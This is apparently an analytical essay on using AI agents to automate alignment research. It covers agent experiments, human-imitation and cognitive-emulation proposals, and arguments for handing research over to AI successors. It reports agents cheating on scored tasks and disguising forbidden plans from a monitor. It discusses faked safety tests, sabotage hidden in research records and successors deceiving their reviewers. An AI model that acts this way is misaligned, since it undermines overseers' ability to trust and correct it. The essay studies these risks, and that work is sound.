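Number-go-up research has produced the most impressive results so far. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AIs more capable than they are. The usual score for such a method is

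performance gap recovered = (result − weak model's result) ÷ (best possible result − weak model's result)

where the best possible result is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the best possible result is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Anthropic reports that two of its researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After five further days and a combined 800 hours of work, agents built on its model Claude had recovered 97%, at a total cost of about $18,000. But the experimenters could calculate this score only because they had the correct answers, which people supervising an AI that knows more than they do would not have.

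In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents problems closer to the everyday work of making a model behave well. The problems were ten known alignment failures, each with several public tests.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by an adversarial prompt |
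| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
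| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel, starting from a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled. Each agent repeated the same steps for up to 48 hours:

1. It read the survey, its own notes and the other agents' results, then chose a method.
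2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code, and rejected it if it used test data or copied the answers of a more capable model.
4. The agent trained a small model with the approved method for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to read.

Each round began in a fresh session, so an agent could learn from its earlier attempts only through its notes. That was enough for steady progress on all ten failures, though Byrnes thinks this kind of learning cannot build up a new field.

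For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its ordinary average would be 60%, but its geometric mean would be zero. This made it harder to do well by exploiting one badly designed test. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

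For each failure, the leading methods beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied a selected method for each failure to a model up to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the improvement remained. In simulated conversations with an adversarial user, the methods reduced nearly all the failures.

These improvements are partial. In one set of comparisons, the agents' full set-up closed between 23% and 29% of the gap on sycophancy. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals", though the blog version of the study had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Anthropic also notes that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, because developers keep training their models to succeed at such tasks.

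Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to what an alignment MVP would have to do. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 to train, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was optimising for this audit, so the score may overstate how well the model would do on failures the audit doesn't cover.

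### The comparison with 28 researchers

For comparison with the agents, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and proposed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The experimenters implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

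The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

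But the human researchers had only one attempt. An agent could see that its method had scored zero because of one neglected test and correct it, while a person could not. The best agent method was also the best of about 150, so its rank was partly due to luck. If all 150 were equally good and random variation typically changed each score by two percentage points, the top score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues mention this bias, and add that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas. They do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It is good evidence that cheap, repeated attempts can beat an experienced person's first idea, but little evidence of what that person would have achieved with as many attempts.

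Starting from one of the researchers' ideas did not seem to help the agents either. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had already read the same human research, so the experiment does not show that they could do without it.

The agents relied heavily on the most popular approaches in that research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones. Two further agents had to keep proposing ideas until a judging model found their ideas new enough. Their winning method for power seeking did much better in the simulated conversations, but their winning method for sycophancy did worse. Solving these problems may not require an idea that only one researcher in a thousand would have. Chen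 and colleagues chose these problems because the field already understood them well enough to measure them.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent submitted the same method again hoping for a luckier score, which some human researchers would also do. In others, agents imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. These attempts were fairly easy to exclude because the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

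### Two questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. The papers were not online, so the agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could judge the results.

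Each agent had six days, including a 24-hour extension, and $3,000 to run the language model, plus money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering successfully. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

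The researchers who wrote the original papers nevertheless rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. In the second paper, the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents started well, with first hypotheses that both authors said resembled their own early approaches. But one agent, which had planned to explore for 42 hours, settled on a method after five. The other tested six approaches on small or artificial examples, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and never resumed its search, although it had more than 100 hours left. The agents repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the flaws that the authors later noticed. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting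 again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

More of the same labour would probably not have helped much, because the agents did not use the resources they already had. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that even several more weeks would not have produced a positive result. They repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different software set-up. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, but it also ran inadequate experiments and made no new contribution.

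Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. Still, the authors' verdicts were not borderline, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* is the better guide to the part of alignment research that lacks tests.

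Kirgis and colleagues also cite a finding from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, that is relevant to Byrnes's argument about learning. Leading models played a complex board game and could take notes on what they had learned, but they did not improve in 30 attempts. Agents with notes did improve in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, although those notes only had to record which methods had scored well.

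### How much research speeds up inside a laboratory

The laboratories' own figures cover far more work than these experiments but are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

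By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, total labour would have grown to 4.1 times its former size. If research speed rises with the square root of parallel labour, as in the earlier example with uploads, research would go about twice as fast. The true speedup could be well below that, because an hour of an agent's running time may contribute less than an hour of a researcher's thought.

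OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. This fits the results of Kirgis and colleagues, since people at OpenAI kept making the decisions that agents handled badly when left alone.

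Anthropic has offered comparable evidence about itself. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic's June 2026 post on AI-assisted AI development cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model. These measurements show that agents are taking on more work, but neither company has shown how much sooner it reaches important results by using them.

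A commenter on Clymer's post had estimated that agents able to do week-long machine learning tasks, but without interesting ideas, might speed up safety work five to ten times if they were cheap and fast enough. Even if agents worked almost instantly, they would have to do 80% of the work for a fivefold speed-up and 90% for a tenfold one. Another commenter thought the share would have to exceed 90% for either, because people also need time to explain tasks and correct mistakes. The two disagreed mainly about what kind of problem alignment is. The second doubted that real progress on it consists mainly of week-long machine learning tasks, and the first replied that ordinary machine learning research could improve the odds without a deep understanding of intelligence.

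Faster alignment research also has to outpace the development of dangerous systems, which the same agents are speeding up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post at the same time calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also warns that people cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

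### What these agents reveal about imitation

None of these experiments used a system trained only to imitate, so they test what research labour can achieve, not whether imitation can supply that labour. In preliminary runs by Kirgis and colleagues, Opus 4.8 worked without writing out its reasoning, and its papers were much worse. But this was the same reinforcement-trained model with one feature turned off. For a direct comparison, someone would have to train a model only on records of researchers at work, then give it the same ten failures, chips and 48-hour limit.

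A human-level imitation might do quite well, because the agents seem to have succeeded mainly through persistence. They used familiar methods, revised them when they scored poorly, and tried about 150 for each failure. Good human researchers could presumably do the same with enough time, which fast copies of them would have. But the agents' reliability in writing code seems likely to have come mostly from reinforcement learning on code graded by tests, which would put the copies at a disadvantage.

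The rejected papers, by contrast, suggest that copying an expert's judgment would be very valuable, though it is difficult for the reasons given earlier. The agents had more than enough labour but, presumably unlike the original authors, lacked the judgment to abandon a bad approach. A faithful imitation of one of those authors would share that judgment, and might therefore do better than a stronger programmer on this kind of project.

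Imitations could also learn from humans to underestimate how much they can do in a given time. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents may have stopped early because they learned from human data but work under very different conditions. A person with seven hours left before a deadline may reasonably decide that a paper is finished. An agent could edit it hundreds of times in that time, but does not seem to take this into account. The problem would be worse for an imitation running at 100 times human speed, because none of its demonstrators ever had that much time.

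### Clients who cannot judge the work

Someone has to decide whether to rely on alignment research, whoever does it. Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares people who hand alignment research to an AI with the client in a comic video who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert cannot make the client understand why this is impossible. Wentworth expects people's own ignorance to limit what they can get from the AI's research more than the AI's ability does.

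A company that knows nothing about design cannot reliably hire a great designer, because it cannot recognise one. Similarly, someone who does not understand alignment cannot reliably prompt a model to imitate a great alignment researcher, because a confident mediocre one looks much the same to them. Trying again does not help, because people who cannot see that the first answer was wrong have no reason to change anything.

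Wentworth recommends that the clients learn more alignment themselves, and thinks even partial knowledge would help. A reviewer of the post replied that Wentworth underrates how much easier it is to understand an idea than to invent one. If people could not recognise good arguments at all, the reviewer argued, even a human who solved alignment could not convince anyone. The reviewer thought outsourcing could be useful if people proceeded slowly, reflected on each proposal and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to provide.

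The two rejected papers are some evidence in the reviewer's favour. The experts easily recognised the bad work, and the AI reviewers recognised much of what was wrong with it. But because both papers were bad, they could not show whether either group would recognise an excellent paper or reject a persuasive but wrong one.

Tools for finding mistakes may help. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that trace a paper's claims through saved records of the research and rerun its analyses. Scientists working with these agents found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. This is a large improvement, but if manual review found two of a paper's 100 errors, finding 14 times as many would still leave 72. Rerunning an analysis also cannot reveal that the researcher measured the wrong thing.

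Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, think such mistakes could lead people to deploy a dangerous system even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Training an agent to win human approval on these tasks makes the problem worse. If reviewers catch 90 out of 100 bad arguments, training rewards the ten they missed, so the agent's later arguments will tend to resemble those ten.

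Combining the evidence is difficult too. If three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all three fail when it is, the chance rises to about 5%. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the risk about fiftyfold, even if the error rate given for each test was correct. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share many assumptions.

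Pure imitation would avoid part of this problem. Nobody would train the imitations to win approval, though they would copy any desire for approval their demonstrators had, and their mistakes should resemble the human mistakes that reviewers know how to find. But a million copies of one researcher would still share her assumptions and produce more research than anyone could read. Bowkis and colleagues add that human research also has hidden errors. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose them, as they exposed the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible ether. In alignment, people might discover an error only after deploying the system.

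### Training for truth-seeking

Clymer was responding to worries like these, which Yudkowsky and Wentworth share, and summarises them as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that if people do not know how to solve a problem, an AI they train to solve it will repeat their confusions.

Clymer proposes training agents to improve their beliefs as well as the best humans do and to report their findings as faithfully as top experts would. Graders would not need to know the right conclusions, because they would judge how an agent changes its mind in response to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. To limit their bias, they would use questions on which they have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions, have them research an important question for the equivalent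 of many months of human work, and ask for a combined answer.

This plan's baseline is imitation. Developers could choose some of the brightest and most reasonable people from every ideological background, train agents to predict their actions, and let the agents do research and debate for a long time. Clymer argues that, to the extent the copies are faithful, trusting them is at least as good as trusting the best humans available. If people could ever work out how to make less biased advisers, these agents could too.

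The argument does not require anyone to check the final answer, so it avoids part of Wentworth's objection. But somebody still has to choose whom to imitate, and in a young field the people who seem most reasonable may share a mistake. The copies also have to remain faithful throughout a long investigation, and Byrnes doubts that imitation can achieve this. One commenter thought that if machine learning generalised well enough to simulate people faithfully, alignment would already be "pretty much solved", because developers could make uploads.

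Clymer guesses that people would probably solve alignment if they had a really long time for safety research, because societies often correct their own failures, for example by setting up new agencies to deal with problems in government. Another commenter did not see why this was evidence that a group of agents would solve a difficult scientific problem, and thought that most groups of people given the task of solving alignment would at some point decide to do something else. If the commenter is right about people, more faithful imitations of them would fail in the same way.

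Clymer proposes testing the agents' ability by leaving recent alignment research out of their training data and seeing how much of it they can rediscover. This would be a fairer test than the ten failures, because the agents would have to find their own questions. It would also be easier to judge than new research, because people already know which results turned out to be useful. But it would not show whether the agents stay truthful on questions nobody has answered, and Clymer says developers would first have to rule out agents that were merely trying to look truthful.

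## Cognitive emulation as a temporary bridge

Clymer would trust imitated researchers because of the people they copy. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed systems that people could trust because people could follow their reasoning. Conjecture was a London company that Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and Sid Black started in 2022 to work on alignment. Its systems would think in human-like steps, stay at about human level by design, and help with science and safety research until something better was ready. The company expected them to need supervision. It wanted systems whose abilities people could predict and limit, and thought building these would be far simpler than building a fully aligned AI.

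### Reasoning that people can read

Conjecture wanted a system to be good at chess for the same reasons people are. The chess models trained on amateur games do not meet this standard, because they may choose the same move as a person without considering anything she considered. A cognitive emulation might instead list a few promising moves, work out the likely replies to each, and compare the results, and people could inspect every step.

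Developers could use ordinary code for one step and a neural network for another. Conjecture cares that each part does what the corresponding step in human thought would do, and that nothing unexpected happens in the background. It uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing why. Some Magic would be unavoidable, but developers should use as little as possible and keep track of where it is. Similarly, programmers using the language Rust must mark as "unsafe" any code that escapes the usual checks on memory.

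An upload would fail this test, because a perfect copy of a brain is as hard to understand as the brain itself. People would trust an upload because they trusted the original person and the copying process. A cognitive emulation doesn't have to resemble anyone in particular, but its developers have to understand it.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes dividing human work into small tasks and building a reusable "macro" for each. To check a scientific paper, for example, one macro might extract the main claim, another might find the relevant measurements, and a third might compare them. If the comparison were wrong, a person could correct that macro and keep the rest. The method depends on someone being able to divide the work, which was hard for the players in the programming relay and for Ought's judges.

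Conjecture also expected to leave out most human emotions, values and desires, so that users could direct the system to many different tasks. This gives up one of the main attractions of imitation. A faithful copy of an honest programmer would probably refuse to help rob a bank, but an emulation of only her programming skills would lack the values behind that refusal. The company aimed to make a safe outcome possible for a careful user, and acknowledged that a malicious or careless one could still cause a disaster.

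### The ceiling as a specification

Most defenders of human imitation try to get around the usefulness ceiling, but Conjecture wanted to enforce it. Laws and workplace rules assume that everyone involved has roughly human abilities. For instance, a bank may require two employees to approve a large transfer because one employee can't easily deceive another. The rule would give little protection against a system that could deceive anybody. Conjecture therefore proposed a test for its own work: replacing the people in any arrangement with emulations shouldn't greatly change how the arrangement behaves.

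A commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* doubted that people know how to keep even human organisations safe. Companies run by humans were racing to build dangerous AI, and Conjecture cited that race as its reason for keeping technical details secret. Another commenter replied that food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times. Both points seem right, since people have had generations to learn from bad food but have almost no experience of managing a race to build superintelligence.

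Human level is also hard to define. One commenter pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they invented positional numerals, so a system limited to human ways of thinking might still discover much better ones. The commenter added that developers could run many emulations at high speed, creating something like a civilisation with thousands of years to think. Each emulation might pass Conjecture's test while the group as a whole became far too capable for existing institutions to handle.

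Developers would therefore have to limit the number and speed of emulations, as well as the ability of each one, to keep the benefits of staying at human level. But most replies to the usefulness ceiling rely on running many emulations at high speed. A laboratory that ran ten emulations at human speed could supervise them much as it supervises ten employees, but could expect only about as much research from them as from ten employees.

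### What Conjecture built

Conjecture grew from seven people to 20 in its first two years, according to Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*. By the end of that year, the company had a platform and an experimental programming language, but cognitive emulation was still the last of five planned phases. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, listed them as follows:

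1. Build a platform on which developers can easily run AI programs.
2. Design a programming language for combining ordinary code with language models.
3. Combine many simple programs without losing track of what the whole system does.
4. Teach a model new knowledge one piece at a time, checking what it learns from each piece.
5. Write programs that emulate human thought.

The platform, tactics.dev, was open to users, and the language, CTAC, was an early proof of concept. Leahy and Alfour said they had already done a fair amount of work on the last two phases, but they left most of their discussion of human cognition for later.

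They explained the third phase using Voyager, another group's system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs. Voyager saved the programs that worked and reused them in later ones, so a person could read the skills it had added. This partly answers Byrnes's worry about frozen weights, because the system became more capable without changing them. But GPT-4 still had to understand each saved program with the same weights, so saving programs could add skills more easily than new concepts.

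The library also became untidy. Leahy and Alfour approved of a general program for mining coal, but Voyager also wrote a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Even if every line is readable, a person can check a hundred clear programs much more easily than ten thousand overlapping ones.

For the fourth phase, Conjecture imagined an "empty" language model that had learned patterns of reasoning but no facts. Developers could then add facts one by one and see what the model inferred from each. This was too expensive for Conjecture, so its researchers worked on adjusting existing models instead. Programs on the company's platform also called ordinary language models. Users could see the prompts a program sent and the answers it received, but not how the model had reached those answers, which left much of the Magic in place.

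Mathematicians have many techniques for finding proofs, which they mostly pass on by talking to each other. One of Leahy and Alfour's goals for the fifth phase was to put such techniques into reusable software. This would have been especially useful for research because the software would have supplied some of the thinking that published papers leave out.

In March 2026, Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was drawing to a close. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Small companies close for many reasons, so the closure is only weak evidence that cognitive emulation cannot work. But the company never publicly demonstrated a human-level emulation, let alone one that had sped up alignment research.

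A commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* predicted in 2023 that such a system would be harder to build than AGI, because it resembled methods that had little success before deep learning. Conjecture itself conceded that its path to AGI would be slower. It compared its approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed a lot of specialised human work, and the alternative to AlphaZero, which was simpler in some ways and much stronger.

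### What a bridge has to do

Conjecture's reason for building human-level systems would still apply if someone else built them. The argument for using them as a bridge is that they only have to provide enough time or labour for a better solution to arrive before anyone deploys a much stronger, unsafe system. They don't have to make the world safe permanently. Conjecture hoped they would greatly speed up work on formal alignment methods that would apply to superintelligence. The systems might also provide time directly, for example by protecting computer networks.

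This standard is much easier to meet than that of a pivotal act, but extra labour does not automatically meet it. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* objected that building more human-like minds would not change the economic and political pressures on AI companies. Suppose a solution to alignment is ten years away and a dangerous system is six years away. If emulations double the speed of both kinds of research, the solution takes five years and the dangerous system three, so the solution still comes too late. Emulations have to help safety research more than they help the development of dangerous systems, or somebody has to restrain that development.

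### Four possible endings

Of the ways the bridge could end, an international halt is the closest to what Conjecture's founders came to rely on. Their roadmap assumed that people would choose not to go "straight for ASI" (artificial superintelligence), just as they avoid building other catastrophic technologies. For policy, Leahy and Alfour referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. A commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* thought governments could slow the race a little but had little hope of stopping it. Even a successful halt would end the need for a bridge only if it were permanent, since a temporary halt would extend the time the bridge has to last.

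Enhanced human researchers, Carlsmith's fallback if an alignment MVP falls short, might exceed the ceiling, but they would take a long time to produce. After years of studying neuroscience and ways to increase human intelligence, the commenter who doubted that governments could stop the race concluded that dangerous AI was much closer than a useful brain emulation. Genetic enhancement would also be slow, since a child born today would probably need more than 20 years to become a researcher.

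Conjecture originally hoped the bridge would end with a solved theory of alignment, with human-level systems doing much of the work. The main argument against counting on this comes from Carlsmith, who doubts that any amount of research at the level of the best humans would be enough.

A handoff could happen without a complete theory. Clymer's argument for trusting faithful copies of the best people supports such a handoff, but the hidden research mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues are a reason to avoid it.

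### How long the bridge would last

All four endings take time, and how much is available depends mostly on other developers. Suppose the leading laboratory builds human-level systems and then deliberately stops there, while its rivals continue. The bridge lasts for

time rivals need to reach human level + time they need to go far beyond it

For the first term, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best openly downloadable models were, on average, about three months behind the best models of any kind. This is only a rough guide, because it relies on benchmark scores, which can make followers look closer than they are, and because rivals with private models may be less than three months behind.

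Nobody knows the second term. A commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* thought the gap between an AI that could help a great deal with alignment and one that was very dangerous was probably small. If rivals needed six months to cross this gap, the bridge would last nine months in total. The table shows what those nine months would be worth if alignment needed another 20 years of research at its present speed.

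| Speed of alignment research | Progress in nine months | Time needed for 20 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the present speed | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 7.5 years | 2 years |
| 100 times | 75 years | about 10 weeks |

At 100 times the present speed, nine months would be more than enough. But experiments that do not speed up could limit the gain to a factor of two, as in the earlier example with uploads. Conjecture's systems would also have kept a person in the loop, which would slow them further. With so small a gain, it makes little difference how far behind rivals are. If they were a year behind instead of three months, the bridge would last 18 months and allow only three years of progress.

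These figures also depend on the leading laboratory building the bridge. If a slower group builds it, stronger systems may already be in use by the time it is ready. Wei Dai raised this timing objection to Cohen's plan.

The 2026 calls to slow AI development, such as the statement in Import AI and the post by OpenAI's chief scientist, could lengthen the bridge if developers heeded them. If every developer within reach of human level worked at half speed, the nine months would become 18. A two-year halt followed by a return to full speed would make it 33 months. If alignment research ran at twice its present speed, 18 months would allow three years of progress at today's pace, and 33 months would allow five and a half years. The gain would be smaller if the slowdown also delayed the tools or experiments that alignment researchers needed.

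An agreement among only the leading companies might add nothing. A non-signatory three months behind could continue at full speed, and would still go far beyond human level after nine months. The signatories would then have to choose between staying at human level and catching up. But an agreement that covered everyone and lasted for the 20 years proposed in *A Narrow Path* would allow 40 years' worth of alignment research, twice what the example requires, even if human-level systems only doubled the speed of that research.

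## Handing over to more capable successors

Without an agreement that long, a developer of human-level systems would probably run out of time before anyone solved alignment. It could then let those systems build and judge their own successors. In another 2025 post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Clymer works out what would justify such a handoff.

Clymer counts a handoff as complete when AI agents do most of a company's research on AI software and human oversight has little effect on whether the situation is safe. This can happen without anyone announcing it. If agents completed 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours, spending one minute on each task would keep about 21 people busy for an eight-hour day, and a minute is far too short to check four hours of work. People might keep approving the results long after they could no longer notice faked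 safety tests.

### Clymer's two conditions

Clymer asks only whether a handoff would be safer than keeping people in charge, since human overseers also make mistakes and leak secrets. To simplify the comparison, Clymer imagines that the company stays the same except that an agent replaces each person. If the people had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the agents had a 15% chance, the handoff would pass this test, though few people would call a 15% risk safe.

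To meet the capability condition, the agents must be better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the job, including engineering, noticing new dangers and anticipating the effects of their own actions. Clymer would assess agents much as companies assess job applicants, by talking to them, watching them work and giving them long projects, such as rediscovering results that developers had left out of their training data. Faithful imitations can only match the judgment of the people they imitate, so they would have to meet this condition through speed and numbers.

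The trust condition is that the agents remain as safe during the work as they appeared to be beforehand. Clymer's main argument for believing this runs:

1. In tests, the agents behave more safely than people do.
2. The tests resemble the work they will do after the handoff.
3. The agents are not faking good behaviour to pass the tests.
4. So they will probably behave about as safely after the handoff.

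Step 2 is hard to satisfy because the work may amount to years of human effort, and a realistic test would take about as long. Clymer therefore suggests that the agents could keep testing one another as their work became more complex. If they start out at least as good as people at keeping themselves safe, they should also be at least as good at preparing for the next stage, and likewise for each stage after that.

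This works only if the agents tend to fail in different ways. A harmful but persuasive idea could spread through a million copies of one researcher with none of them objecting. The argument is therefore stronger for imitations of a varied group than for copies of the single best person.

Clymer also considers handing over to agents that nobody fully trusts. These agents might find it too hard to coordinate against a system of checks and balances, or might cooperate because they expect a share of the benefits. Clymer sees these measures mainly as extra protection.

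Another of Clymer's arguments uses human imitations directly. A developer trains a system to simulate members of its own safety team. The simulated researchers run thousands of experiments, do the equivalent of several years of work, and conclude that the developer should hand over to some other AI. If the simulations are faithful, the developer has learned what its real team would have concluded after the same work, and has little reason to have the team repeat it.

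People would still have to check that the simulations were faithful. Clymer suggests reading samples of the records and asking whether the researchers had considered particular objections. If 1% of the records contained sabotage, someone who read 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding an example. If only one record in 100,000 contained the decisive falsehood, the chance would be 0.3%. Monitoring software could flag suspicious records for readers, but if the researchers deliberately avoided an important experiment, there would be no record of that experiment to flag.

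### Successors that imitate nobody

In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Yudkowsky pressed the "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection with an example. He imagined a foundation that holds essay contests to find out what it is getting wrong about AI, but its judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay. If the foundation trained an AI on those judgments, the AI would presumably learn to reassure the judges.

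Clymer replied by proposing a chain of imitations. A simulation of Yudkowsky working for three months would create a simulation of him working for six months, which would create one of him working for twelve, and so on. Ten doublings would extend three months to 256 years. Each simulation would only have to judge a successor slightly more capable than itself, and ten three-month simulations working together might be able to tell whether a six-month simulation was as competent as it should be.

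Yudkowsky doubted that the chain could start. He thought that any system able to simulate him would begin to reflect on itself and become dangerous. Another commenter objected that many calculations cannot be split among parallel workers, and that workers who take turns can pass each other only limited information. They cited Ought's experiments as evidence that dividing work this way fails in practice.

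Clymer conceded that the chain was probably very inefficient and had chosen it because it was simple to discuss. Clymer instead expected people to use rewards to train agents more intelligent than themselves, on automatically generated tasks with known answers, and then add a little training under assisted human supervision. Those agents would create their successors in much the same way until they found a safer method.

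Handing over to a successor trained for results greatly reduces what imitation can contribute to safety. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument covers only systems that imitate people, so it does not apply to the successor. The 2021 theorem about cautious imitation does not help either, because the demonstrator might also approve a dangerous successor by mistake.

The successor's safety would then depend on how well the imitators judged it. One advantage of imitators over other AI reviewers would be that people already know the judgment they copy. A laboratory might know from years of experience that one colleague is careful with statistics and another gives in too easily, and choose its reviewers accordingly.

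Imitators could also spend far more time checking. If 1,000 of them worked at ten times human speed for three months, they would do 2,500 reviewer-years of work, compared with 12.5 from a human team of 50 in the same time. They could read all the records instead of a sample, and look for missing experiments.

The extra hours would help with flaws that a careful person would eventually notice. If each reviewer independently had a 1% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that all 1,000 missed it would be about one in 23,000. But if the original reviewer could never follow the successor's reasoning well enough to see the flaw, her copies could not either. If 30% of dangerous successors had only flaws of this kind, no amount of reviewing by her copies would catch those successors.

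Successors might also deceive their reviewers. One commenter on Clymer's post argued that developers who train a system to stop showing signs of deception mostly make it better at deceiving them. Another suggested using such signs only to reject a system, then training a new one by a different method. Suppose half of all attempts produce a deceptive system, and a test catches 80% of those and never rejects an honest one. One in six of the systems that pass would still be deceptive. This is much better than one in two, but still a very high risk for a system that will design the next generation.

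### Trust across ten generations

A handoff probably would not end with one successor. If each generation has a probability p of passing on the intended goals, and the generations succeed or fail independently, the probability that all n of them do so is

pⁿ

With p = 0.98, the probability that all ten generations succeed is about 0.82. A one-in-fifty risk of failure, which might seem acceptable for a single step, therefore becomes nearly one in five over the whole chain. For the chain to succeed with probability 0.99, each generation would have to succeed with probability about 0.999.

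Taking smaller steps does not necessarily reduce the total risk. Five large steps with a 4% risk each are about as dangerous as ten smaller ones with a 2% risk each. Splitting a step in two helps only if each new step has less than half the risk of the original.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

| Assumption about the ten generations | Probability that the tenth has the intended goals |
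|---|---|
| Independent 2% risks, with no repair | 0.82 |
| A 2% risk that all generations share | 0.98 |
| Risks that rise steadily from 2% to 11%, with no repair | 0.51 |
| 2% risks, but a generation with the wrong goals has a 50% chance of producing one with the right goals | 0.96 |
| As above, but half of the errors are permanent | 0.89 |

In the second row, every generation checks its successor by the same method, which has a 2% chance of being worthless and otherwise never fails. The developer takes one risk instead of ten, so shared errors make this chain safer than the simple calculation suggests.

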